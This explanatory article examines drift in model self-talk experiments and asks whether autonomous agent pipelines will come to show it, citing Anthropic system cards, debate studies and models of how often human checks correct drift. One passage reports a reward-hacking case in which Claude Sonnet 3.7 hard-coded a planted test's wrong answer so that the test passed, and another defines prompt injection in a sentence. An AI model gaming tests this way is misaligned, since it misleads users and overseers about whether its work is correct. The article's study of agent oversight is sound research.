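# Growing agent autonomy and whether production AI pipelines will come to resemble open-ended model self-talk

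## Self-talk experiments, agent pipelines and the argument that links them

In a self-talk experiment, copies of one language model exchange messages with no task and no human taking part. AI developers and academic researchers run these experiments to see what a model does when nothing directs it, and the conversations often end with the copies repeating themselves or constantly returning to one subject. Companies deploy the same models as agents, which use tools to write software, answer customers and process data under some human supervision. Several researchers have suggested that agents working for longer with less supervision will come closer to the conditions of the experiments, and that similar behavior may then appear in real work.

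### Models, instances and harnesses

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. A developer can run many copies of one model at the same time, and each running copy is called an instance. Instances of the same model have identical trained parameters and differ only in their context, which is the text each has received. The context window is the maximum combined length of the text an instance receives and the text it produces.

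The model stores nothing between calls. The harness, the software around the model, assembles the context, sends it, acts on the reply and decides whether to call the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each request carries the whole conversation so far, so each new context begins with the old one and the text keeps growing. Once the text passes a set length, the harness compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter stand-in and continuing from there.

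Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent can use tools. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes, for instance to run a command on a computer. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to that reply as one turn, which may include hundreds of tool calls. In a self-talk experiment, a turn is usually a single message from one instance, so thirty turns of self-talk can involve far fewer model calls than thirty turns of coding.

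### One conversation and one coding run

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a typical experiment in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the testing report published with the model. Anthropic connected the model to another instance of itself for 30 turns and opened each conversation with some phrasing of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". The middle column below follows one of these conversations, and the right-hand column follows Bolin's worked example, in which a user wants a diagram added to a README, the file that introduces a software project.

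| Step | Two instances of Claude Mythos Preview | One Codex run |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The seed instruction leaves both instances free to do anything | The user asks for an architecture diagram; the harness adds file permissions and the working folder |
| First output | A greeting, a remark that there is no agenda, and a question about what the other instance is drawn to | A tool call that prints the README |
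| What comes back | A message from the other instance | The contents of the file |
| Middle | The instances discuss whether their professed uncertainty is a performance, then write a sonnet about a function that calls itself | The model can make further tool calls, and the harness appends each result |
| Attempt to finish | One instance announces that it will let the next symbol be the last word; the other thanks it and makes the same promise | The model reports that it has added the diagram, and control returns to the user |
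| Afterwards | Emoji and goodbyes continue | The user objects that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and a new turn begins |

In the middle column, a model wrote every word that entered either context after the seed instruction. The coding run also took in the file, the computer's response to commands and the user's complaint. These are outside input, meaning anything in an agent's context that no model wrote. Outside input can't always be distinguished from model output in a log. For example, a README that another agent wrote last week appears as an ordinary tool result, but it is still model output.

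### What counts as chain drift

Chain drift is a cumulative change in behaviour across a series of exchanges in which model output becomes model input. The research literature has several neighbouring terms, most of them tied to a goal. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, define context drift as the gradual divergence of a model's outputs from goal-consistent behaviour across turns. Their measure compares two models that receive the same conversation. At turn *t* the model under test assigns probabilities *q<sub>t</sub>* to the possible continuations, and a trusted reference model assigns probabilities *p<sub>t</sub>*. The divergence is

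*D<sub>t</sub>* = *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*q<sub>t</sub>* ‖ *p<sub>t</sub>*),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they part. Goal drift, in the sense of Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, is an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal its instructions gave it.

Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a definition of drift in multi-agent systems based on the accumulation of small changes. In his example, a routing agent slowly comes to favour some of its sub-agents, and its queries increasingly use stock phrases. Each change is minor, but together they harm the work. Rath's data are simulated, but the definition does not depend on them.

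A self-talk experiment has no goal to depart from, so the baseline for chain drift is behaviour at the start of the chain. Rath similarly uses the first 20 interactions of a workflow as the baseline for the rest. Drift in this sense need not be harmful, and may even be useful, as when two agents settle into a terser way of reporting to each other. It also need not lead to a particular end state. When conversations with many different starting points settle into the same pattern, that pattern is an attractor state. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) borrows the term from dynamical systems.

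Some faults come from a single step, as when an agent gets a file path wrong and the command fails, while others come from the accumulated context. One way to tell the two apart is to give the model the same step many times without the preceding history. If the fault remains as common, the step itself caused it, and if it mostly disappears, the accumulated context did. The two causes can overlap, because later steps may build on an early mistake. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* warns of such compounding errors.

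In manipulation, somebody wants to change the agent's behaviour and supplies text to do it. A user may do this openly, by pressing the agent to drop an instruction. Prompt injection is covert. Anthropic defines it as an attacker hiding a malicious instruction in content that the agent processes for the user, such as a web page or an email. Chain drift can happen without anyone trying to change the behaviour, but published tests of drift often include such pressure. In one task from Dongre and colleagues, a model must keep to a formal style while later instructions ask more and more insistently for a conversational one, and some of the settings that Arike and colleagues use apply adversarial pressure. Results from such tests therefore reflect resistance to pressure as well as drift.

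Agents can also cut corners to finish a task, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes it as satisfying the rules of a task while violating its purpose. In one example, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write a function that computes integrals, and planted a test that expected 0.152621 when the correct value is about 0.8427. The model added code that recognised the test's input and returned the wrong number. An agent that does this stays focused on its target throughout, and the checkable result that ought to restrain drift is what encourages the shortcut.

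### The six self-talk conditions

Six features distinguish the experiment from ordinary work. A production pipeline, meaning one or more agents deployed to do real work for a user or organisation, usually replaces most of them.

1. No outside input. Beyond the seed instruction, neither instance receives anything except model output. A working agent receives tool results and the output of code it has run, which Anthropic calls "ground truth" from the environment, along with messages from people.

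2. No set task. The instances may do as they like. A pipeline starts from a command, or from a discussion with a user that settles what the job is, and the harness often adds standing instructions for the project.

3. No checkable result. Nothing in the experiment makes the sonnet right or wrong. A coding agent has a test suite, and a customer-support agent has the customer's word on whether the problem is solved. These checks are partial: Anthropic still recommends human review of code, because tests that confirm a function works may miss whether it suits the larger system.

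4. No stopping rule. The experimenter's limit of 30 turns cuts the conversation off, but nothing inside it counts as being finished. In a pipeline the run typically ends when the task does, and developers commonly set a maximum number of iterations as well. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also ran a version of self-talk in which the instances could end the conversation, which removes this one condition and leaves the rest.

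5. A partner that is the same model. Any habit on one side is also present on the other. A lone coding agent deals instead with a person and a computer. Teams of agents may bring the condition back. In a common design one model call drafts and another criticises the draft, in a loop, and both calls can go to the same model.

6. Earlier output carried forward. Here the pipeline offers no replacement. Codex resends its own earlier messages and tool calls with every request, just as a self-talk harness does, and the difference lies in how much outside input sits between them. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) isolates this condition in a severe form: the experimenters give an agent a context in which a weaker agent has already strayed from the goal, and observe whether the new agent returns to it.

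These conditions can be partly met. A test suite may cover a tenth of a program, and a task such as "keep the website in good shape" gives an agent a direction but no stopping point.

### The argument in four premises

The forecast that autonomy will make drift a practical problem rests on four premises.

1. Agents can do ever longer tasks.
2. People use that ability to run agents for longer with fewer human interventions.
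3. Persistent agents and agent teams fill this running with model-written text and self-set work.
4. Drift in self-talk comes from the six conditions, and appears wherever they hold.

These premises imply that drift matters more as autonomy grows. The conclusion is comparative, and it could be true even of a billing agent that never produces the turtle emojis seen in self-talk experiments. Parts of the reasoning appear in the research literature. Ko and Geiping, for example, justify their study of model-to-model debate by its relevance to autonomous deployments of several agents under limited human oversight.

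Premise 1 concerns ability. The usual evidence for it is the task horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the most widely cited estimates. For the premise to hold, this horizon must keep growing, and growth on test tasks must carry over to the jobs that organisations give to agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that a five-hour horizon means the task would take a person five hours, and the model may need far less time. The tests also take place in an idealised setting, without human interaction or real consequences. Measuring a success rate requires some way of scoring the work, so a horizon is evidence about tasks that somebody can check.

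Whether people hand over more control is a separate question. Premise 2 requires unattended running time, the clock time an agent works between two human inputs, to rise. It also requires human interventions, in which a person approves, corrects, interrupts or redirects the agent, to become rarer for a given amount of work. Greater ability does not guarantee either change. Anthropic notes that a better model may finish the same job sooner and that parallel sub-agents also shorten a run, while more ambitious assignments lengthen it. The company uses "deployment overhang" to mean autonomy that models could handle but do not exercise in practice, and premise 2 requires users to let them exercise it. Supervision can also change form without shrinking much. A user who stops approving every action may watch the run and interrupt when something looks wrong, and an agent that stops to ask a question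 needs a person to answer it.

Premise 3 requires model-written text to make up a growing share of the context, and it requires agents to choose some of their own work. Longer unattended runs are not enough, because even a full night's run can be full of test results. Both conditions become possible with a persistent agent, which keeps state between sessions and can start work without a new human request, or with a team of agents that write one another's instructions. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) built an extreme case. His harness calls the agent again as soon as it finishes, passes its closing note into the next cycle, preserves its stored memories, and lets a human operator answer but not normally start a conversation. Szeider suggests that the tendencies such an agent displays could surface in conventional deployments during idle periods, unclear tasks or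 recovery from errors. If he is right, premise 3 doesn't need a permanently taskless agent, because gaps in ordinary work would be enough. But idle periods matter only if the harness keeps calling the model when no work is waiting, since an idle agent writes nothing unless it is called.

Premise 4 makes one claim about cause and another about transfer. Scott Alexander's blog essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) offers a mechanism for the causal claim. Suppose someone asks an image generator to reproduce a picture, feeds the copy back in and repeats this hundreds of times. Each copy is slightly off, and if the errors lean in one direction, they accumulate until the picture is a caricature. In Alexander's view, conversation between two instances of a model has the same recursive structure, so a bias too slight to notice in one answer builds up "absent any grounding".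 In the simplest version, a shift of *b* per exchange becomes *nb* after *n* exchanges, assuming that the shifts keep the same direction and size and that nothing pulls the behaviour back.

Premise 4 is true only if outside input, tasks and checks keep such a bias small in ordinary use. But the effect may depend on other things. Szeider thinks the patterns in his runs probably reflect training data and architecture, and an instruction to act freely may itself invite talk about the model's own nature, in which case removing the tests from a coding pipeline need not produce anything similar. If the effect requires all six conditions together, one good test suite is enough to prevent it, but if carried-forward output is sufficient, coding agents have always met the requirement. Experiments can narrow this down by changing a few conditions at a time. Szeider removes the partner and still gives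 no task, while Ko and Geiping keep the partner and supply a subject to debate.

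## What model instances do when they talk without a task

Anthropic has published detailed counts of what happens in self-talk experiments, first for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and then for several generations of Claude models in April 2026. Ko and Geiping studied models from other developers, but had them debate a given topic instead of letting them talk freely.

### The bliss attractor in Claude Opus 4

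In May 2025 Anthropic reported on conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 that began with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of them, the instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30 most conversations had reached cosmic unity as a theme, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

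The 90–100% figure applies to the opening subject. The system card gives no figure for the spiritual ending, only the word "most". Ko and Geiping apply "upward of 90%" to the whole progression, which is more than the card supports.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The emoji averages are less representative. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about 90% of the total, and five in six conversations had none.

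In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Bowman and Fish, who both worked at Anthropic, said the pattern needed little prompting. Fish had set up a batch of open-ended conversations with as little steering as possible, and basically all of them moved from consciousness to gratitude and then to something like bliss. Bowman had been writing prompts to elicit a different behaviour, the apocalyptic prophecy seen in some online transcripts of Claude instances talking to each other. The prophecy hardly ever appeared, while the bliss pattern kept turning up. Prompts could steer the instances away from bliss, but instances that were just given a subject to talk about tended to reach a natural stopping point, express gratitude for the conversation and continue into bliss from there.

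Anthropic found that instances that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically stopped without any spiritual exchange, emoji or silence. Most of the 30 turns in the standard version therefore come after the instances would have stopped if they could.

### Later Claude models end differently

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview compares several generations of Claude in the same experiment, with 200 conversations per model. Anthropic classified each conversation by its dominant topic and final state.

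| Model | Most common topic | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%) |

None of the compared models from the 4.5 generation onward shows the bliss ending. In 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations, the messages shrank to single emoji. The sampling error on these shares is at most about seven percentage points either way, so the differences between generations are too large to be chance.

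Emoji use doesn't follow a steady trend across Opus models. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 emoji per conversation and Opus 4.5 averaged 0.2, but most conversations between instances of the next model, Opus 4.6, ended in emoji. Someone who knew how Opus 4.5 behaved could not have predicted how Opus 4.6's conversations would end.

The change in topic is partly due to how the conversations are classified. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. However, the uncertainty discussed in Mythos Preview's conversations is mostly about its own experience, and they often open with a question about what the other instance's experience is like. A broader classification would count many of these conversations as being about consciousness too.

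In some conversations, the instances began by inventing a small task or question to pursue together. They drifted away from it within a few turns, then either signalled that the conversation should end or fell into repetitive loops. An invented task has no user waiting for the result and no test to fail, so nothing in the conversation brings the instances back to it.

Anthropic describes the differences between models as distinct "personalities" but leaves open whether they are more than trained habits of style. Its later system cards, including the 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, list no comparable section.

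### Debates within and between models

In June 2026 Ko and Geiping published a study of 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, including zoos, the death penalty and corporate tax. Each debate opened with a neutral statement of the issue. Ko and Geiping instructed one side that it believed a viewpoint in favour and the other that it believed the opposite. Both sides were instances of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play. The debates had no checkable result, and the debaters received no outside input after the opening.

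Ko and Geiping compared the conversations using text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 384 per message, that a separate model computes from a passage so that passages with similar content or wording get similar lists. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average embedding so that a debate about zoos could be compared with one about tax. *mapping llm attractor states*, a LessWrong post by Bricknell (2026), illustrates why the topic's influence needs to be removed. Several clustering methods sorted the output of the model DeepSeek v3 into five groups, largely according to the content of the input conversations. About 20% of the inputs bordered on pornography, and their outputs formed a separate "sensual / embodied" cluster.

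The last message of each debate is its endpoint. If a model has an attractor, its endpoints should lie together and apart from those of other models, and Ko and Geiping measure this with a basin separation score. For a model *A*, let *W*(*A*) be the average squared distance of its endpoints from their centre *μ<sub>A</sub>*. Let *d*²(*A*, *B*) be the average squared distance between an endpoint of *A* and an endpoint of another model *B*. The score uses whichever other model is closest:

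*S*(*A*) = min<sub>*B*≠*A*</sub> *d*²(*A*, *B*) / *W*(*A*).

| Model | Basin separation score |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 |

Ko and Geiping interpret a score above one as separation, and all eight models pass. But no model could fail this test. The average squared distance between two sets of points can be expanded as

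*d*²(*A*, *B*) = *W*(*A*) + *W*(*B*) + ‖*μ<sub>A</sub>* − *μ<sub>B</sub>*‖²,

so the score equals one plus a quantity that is never negative. Two models with the same centre and the same spread would score 2, and half of the models in the table score less than that.

The squared distance between the centres of Claude Haiku's and Gemini Flash's endpoints works out at about 0.32, slightly more than Haiku's published spread of 0.30. Nemotron's squared distance from Gemini Flash is about 0.12, much less than its published spread of 0.37. Nemotron's and Gemini Flash's endpoints could still occupy different regions, because sets of points in 384 dimensions can be clearly separated in a few directions while varying widely in the rest.

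The repeat tests are stronger evidence. Ko and Geiping replaced the opposing roles with two neutral discussants, and the models still moved into separate regions. When they ran selected debates three times with different random seeds, each model returned to a comparable region. The conversations also started close together and moved apart over successive turns, so the result doesn't simply reflect fixed differences in writing style.

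Only three of the eight models have attractors if the term requires different starting points to converge. The spread between messages on different topics fell from the first turn to the last for Gemini Flash (from 0.257 to 0.155), GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5, but grew for the other five. Ko and Geiping therefore call the regions "attractor-like" and describe them as broad and dependent on topic.

### How models influence each other in mixed pairs

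When two different models debate, their endpoints are usually closer together than in self-play. Across 17 pairs, Ko and Geiping found that the distance shrank by 23.6% on average. It shrank by 68% for the pairing of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, and grew slightly for that of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

To find out which model moves in mixed play, Ko and Geiping draw a line from a model's self-play endpoint to its partner's and measure how far along it the model's mixed-play endpoint lies. Zero means the model did not move along this line, and one means it moved the full distance. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average, 0.67, and Claude Haiku had the lowest, 0.27. Every partner moved toward Haiku more than Haiku moved toward it, but the difference was only 0.04 for Qwen 3.5, compared with 0.54 for Nemotron. Chance can raise these values, because if a model's self-play endpoint happens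 to lie unusually far from its partner's, any other run will look like movement toward the partner. Most models also moved considerably in directions unrelated to their partner.

The influence also appears in the text, where models made more remarks about the conversation itself when debating Claude Haiku than in self-play. Ko and Geiping had another language model rate every turn for eight traits on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku scored 0.33 for this trait, which they call meta-commentary, well above Qwen 3.5 at 0.12. Anthropic independently found the same distinctive trait using different prompts and measures, with no debate topic. In its experiments, half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself.

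If the reviewer came from another developer, the two partners would no longer be the same model, but they could still influence each other. In a pipeline that pairs Haiku with a more malleable model, both models' work might show Haiku's habits.

### What embeddings leave out

Embeddings can show that one model's late messages differ systematically from another's, and that the difference recurs when the experiment is repeated. They are a poor guide to whether the messages are true or what an agent would do after writing them. Two notes describing software fixes could have nearly the same embedding even if one fix works and the other deletes data.

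Ko and Geiping found a similar gap. After every turn, they asked the debaters how much they agreed with statements about the topic. Messages from Grok 4.1 debaters on opposing sides became similar in embedding space, but their stated positions stayed apart. For the Gemini and GPT models, similar embeddings came with softer positions. A monitoring system that tracked only embeddings could not distinguish these two outcomes.

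### Competing explanations

Alexander's theory that small biases accumulate as each instance responds to the other fits several of these results. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview tends to wind down conversations with human users earlier than they expect. When one user pointed this out, the model replied with a paragraph about its difficulty in not ending and deliberately broke off mid-sentence. Two instances with this habit keep responding to each other's farewells with more farewells, which could explain why most of their conversations end in talk about being unable to finish. Bowman also thinks the theory is about right. He says fine-tuning leaves the models tending to steer conversations in a warm and curious direction, and that building on this tendency 50 times produces mantras and spiral emoji.

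The interviewer Clara Collier objected that a self-reinforcing process should become more and more manic, but these conversations calm down. Fish agreed that simple extrapolation doesn't explain this. Bowman and Fish had seen a series of "phase changes", from coherent discussion of consciousness to speculation, then to manic bliss and finally to near-silence. A constant push in one direction can't produce this sequence. The opinions of Ko and Geiping's neutral discussants also fit the theory poorly, because they settled at levels that differed by model instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

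The theory can fit these results if the bias depends on the text so far, so that long exchanges of thanks make shorter replies more likely, and short replies make silence more likely. But this version can fit almost any sequence after the fact. A stricter test would measure a model's tendencies in single replies and use them to predict where its conversations end. Neither Anthropic nor Ko and Geiping tried this.

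Another explanation starts from the assistant character that developers train a model to play. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in the essay *The Void* (2025) that developers never fully defined this character, and that models fill the gaps with patterns from human writing and later training. Alexander combines this idea with his own in the Astral Codex Ten essay, suggesting that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie", with a slight inclination toward spiritual talk. On this account, the character determines which bias gets amplified.

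If the character matters, end states should differ between developers and change when a developer changes its training. Both predictions hold so far. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that GPT-5.2 instances turn to engineering and building things. The post also follows the open model OLMo through successive stages of training. Late in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, every conversation got stuck in word-for-word repetition. After the next stage, which trains the model on preferences between answers, the conversations covered varied topics. The sample was only about five conversations per stage, but all the versions had the same earlier training, so the later stages must account for the difference.

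The Claude results can't isolate the cause in this way. Bowman pointed out that successive Claude models differ in their training data, their fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of it, so comparing them is far from a controlled experiment.

The character explanation works less well for talk about consciousness. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models with prompts that kept them focused on their own processing. Models from all three families produced first-person reports of experience, and their descriptions were more alike than descriptions of any control state. The subject is therefore not unique to Claude's character. However, these prompts asked for self-reference, whereas Claude Opus 4 reached the subject without being directed to it.

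A third explanation is that the instances run out of material. Without outside input, they can only draw on their training and the conversation so far. In the GPT-5.2 conversations, for example, one instance revises a "Growth Contract" to version 3.1 and asks the other for the details it needs to continue. The other replies that it can't supply them. Both instances are still behaving like assistants, but there is no user to answer their questions.

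The early exits of Claude Opus 4 also suggest that instances produce much of the strange text because the harness keeps asking for replies after they have finished. When Anthropic changed the stopping rule but still gave the instances little outside input, the bliss ending largely disappeared.

Another Anthropic test helps separate the effect of having little new material from the effect of the partner. Testers repeatedly sent Claude Mythos Preview the word "hi", which added almost no information, yet the model wrote long serial stories with recurring characters, such as two ducks and a shelf of prime numbers with names like Gerald and Maureen. The stories differed between runs, and some grew more sentimental or elaborate. The model's own earlier text was enough to sustain this development. The goodbye loop may need a partner that returns each farewell, which a user who only types "hi" does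 not do.

Together, these explanations fit the evidence best. Missing input and the inability to stop would explain why conversations lose direction, training would explain where they go next, and repeated exchange would turn a mild tendency into a dominant one. The evidence is strongest for training, because end states change between versions of a model while the set-up stays the same. The role of outside input is the least tested. None of these studies adds new information to a conversation that has already begun to loop and measures whether it recovers. The pattern can also occur when a model has a task, since Anthropic saw the bliss state in about 13% of audit conversations that assigned Claude Opus 4 a task or role.

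### Changing end states and short tests

Between May 2025 and April 2026, the typical ending of task-free conversations between Claude models changed from bliss to single emoji to circular goodbyes. If autonomous agents drift as forecast, companies can't prepare by looking for one known pattern. A filter for spiritual language would have worked on the 2025 models but missed their successors' loops. Measuring how much new content each message adds would be more likely to catch all three endings.

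The disappearance of bliss from the 4.5 generation also shows that a new model can lose one end state and still settle into another. Settling is common but not universal. The main ending accounts for 55–66% of conversations in the three most recent models for which Anthropic gives a figure. These experiments therefore support only a modest prediction, that agents without tasks, checks and outside input are likely to lose direction in a way that depends on the model.

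These experiments provide much less evidence about what happens over long periods. Anthropic's conversations lasted 30 turns and Ko and Geiping's lasted 20, or 10 for Claude Opus because of the cost, whereas one coding request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Bowman and Fish observed that very long conversations between Claude instances go from manic to peaceful to almost empty, with many blank turns and then perhaps a single candle emoji. An experimenter who stopped such a conversation early would therefore record bliss as the "end state" instead of silence.

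## When drift builds up and when it levels off

Any claim about agents that run for thousands of turns needs an assumption about how drift grows. If every exchange adds the same small shift, as in the simplest version of Alexander's theory, a run ten times as long drifts ten times as far. Dongre and colleagues argue in *Drift No More?* that drift tends to settle around a fixed level, because something pulls behaviour back once it has strayed.

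### The drift recurrence

Their model gives the drift at the next turn in terms of the drift at the current one:

*D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *D<sub>t</sub>* + *g*(*D<sub>t</sub>*) + *η<sub>t</sub>* − *δ<sub>t</sub>*.

Here *D<sub>t</sub>* is the drift at turn *t*, measured as divergence from the reference model, GPT-4.1, which also receives the original goal. *g*(*D<sub>t</sub>*) is the systematic change per turn, which can depend on how far the model has already drifted. The noise *η<sub>t</sub>* is random variation, for instance from sampling, of size at most *ε*. The correction *δ<sub>t</sub>* is the effect of an intervention such as a reminder, and is zero without one.

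Whether drift builds up depends on *g*. If *g* is positive at low drift and negative at high drift, a restoring pull tends to return drift from either side to a level *D*\*, where the expected change is zero. If *g* stays at the same positive value, drift grows linearly. If *g* increases with drift, growth accelerates, as it does in Rath's simulation. A stability index in that simulation fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400, but these figures reflect the simulation's assumptions.

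Dongre and colleagues also derive a bound on the distance from *D*\*:

|*D<sub>t</sub>* − *D*\*| ≤ *λ<sup>t</sup>* |*D*<sub>0</sub> − *D*\*| + (*ε* − *δ̄*)/(1 − *λ*),

where *δ̄* is the average correction and *λ* is the fraction of any departure from *D*\* that survives each turn. They assume that *λ* lies between 0 and 1, which amounts to assuming a restoring pull, so the bound can't be evidence that one exists. It also fails when corrections are larger than the noise, because the right-hand side eventually becomes negative and a distance cannot. They present it as illustrative.

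### What the experiments found

The evidence comes from two tests of eight to ten turns, in which divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated within a range instead of climbing steadily. One was the rewriting task that pressed models to abandon a formal style. In the other, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 7B played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard, in simulated customer-service conversations from τ-bench.

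Reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations lowered average divergence by 6–12%. Another model, o1, rated how well the simulated customers kept to their goals and profiles, and the average ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

Dongre and colleagues tested for a restoring force by fitting the line *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *D<sub>t</sub>* = *a* + *bD<sub>t</sub>*. They interpret a negative *b* as evidence of this force and estimate the settling level as −*a*/*b*. Without reminders, *b* was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B.

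A simpler explanation for a slope near −1 is that each turn's divergence is an independent draw around an average *μ*. The expected next value is then *μ* whatever the current value *D<sub>t</sub>* is, so the expected change is *μ* − *D<sub>t</sub>*, a line with a slope of −1. In that case nothing pulls drift back, because no drift carries over from one turn to the next. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit, and in such a short series even a random walk tends to produce a negative slope.

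Other fits are more problematic. For Llama 3.1 8B with reminders, *b* was −2.44, so each departure from the settling level would be multiplied by 1 + *b* = −1.44 at the next turn, and drift would swing above and below that level by growing amounts. Reminders lowered this model's estimated settling level from 20.4 to 17.6 but raised that of Llama 3.1 70B from 14.8 to 15.7. The experiments are decent evidence against rapid build-up within ten turns, but they don't show what happens over hundreds.

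### An illustrative example: how often to check

The numbers in this example are invented. Drift starts at zero, and there is no noise.

With *g*(*D*) = 0.05 − 0.1*D*, each turn adds 0.05 and removes a tenth of the existing drift. Setting *g* to zero gives *D*\* = 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The gap to that level shrinks by a tenth per turn, so

*D<sub>t</sub>* = 0.5(1 − 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>).

With a restoring pull, drift is 0.33 after 10 turns and almost exactly 0.5 after 100, and it stays there however long the run continues. With *g*(*D*) = 0.05 there is no restoring pull, so *D<sub>t</sub>* = 0.05*t*, and drift reaches 5 after 100 turns and 50 after 1,000.

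Now suppose a person checks the agent every *k* turns and halves whatever drift has built up. Let *P* be the drift just before a check. Without a restoring pull, the check leaves *P*/2 and the next *k* turns add 0.05*k*. The peaks stop changing when

*P* = *P*/2 + 0.05*k*, which gives *P* = 0.1*k*.

Checks every 10 turns therefore give a steady peak of 1, and checks every 100 turns give a steady peak of 10. In the second case the peaks rise gradually towards 10 (5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on), so a short trial would underestimate the eventual level.

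With the restoring pull, only a fraction 0.9<sup>*k*</sup> of the drift left by one check survives until the next. The condition for a steady peak becomes

*P* = 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>*P*/2 + 0.5(1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>), so *P* = 0.5(1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>).

| Steady peak | Check every 10 turns | Check every 100 turns | No checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a restoring pull | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
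| Without a restoring pull | 1 | 10 | No limit |

Removing nine out of ten checks makes peak drift ten times as high if nothing else pulls behaviour back, but raises it by about a quarter if something does. Measured rates of human intervention are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else restrains the agent.

The example favors human checks because it assumes that each check halves the drift, so a check removes more when more has built up. A reviewer who can fix only a limited amount might instead remove 1 unit per check. That is enough with checks every 10 turns, when 0.5 units have built up. With checks every 100 turns, 5 units build up between checks, so drift grows by 4 units per cycle indefinitely.

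Recovery matters more when drift is noisy. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) analyses a continuous version of the recurrence with drift rate *α*, recovery rate *γ* and noise strength *σ*. Drift settles around an average of *α*/*γ* with variance *σ*²/(2*γ*), so doubling the recovery rate halves both. Without recovery, random steps also accumulate, and separate runs keep spreading apart even if the average shift is zero.

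### Looking for a restoring pull

A more direct test is to push a model away from its usual behaviour, stop pushing and see whether it returns. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) did this with simulated users who shared increasingly personal information and then went back to shallow conversation. Four turns later, between 38% (Phi-4) and 78% (Qwen3-32B) of the shift in the models' behaviour remained. If the same fraction remains after each turn, *λ* is between about 0.79 and 0.94, so the invented value of 0.9 is at least plausible for this kind of shift. The test doesn't show whether the remaining shift would have faded too.

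Drift may come from the model's input. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used a direction in the internal activations of three open models to measure how far they moved from their usual assistant character. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for bounded tasks kept the models near the assistant character, while emotional disclosures and demands that the models reflect on themselves moved them away.

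On this evidence, a steady supply of ordinary requests would keep an agent's drift near a constant level. In self-talk, each message comes from an instance that may also be drifting, so that level can move. The users in this study were also language models, each with an assigned personality and topic, so the content of a message may matter more than whether a person wrote it.

Whether drift levels off also depends on the instruction. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it. The text settled around a stable meaning when the instruction was to paraphrase, but the same model's text did not settle when the instruction was to negate. Tacheny calls this second result "unbounded divergence", but the embeddings all lie on a sphere, where distances have a maximum, so the text kept moving without getting ever further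 away.

Some effects level off within a few turns. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments after a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history shifted the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and 5 earlier turns had the same effect as 50. However, Temkit fixed the mix of earlier answers in advance, whereas in a pipeline a biased answer would join the history and could bias the next one.

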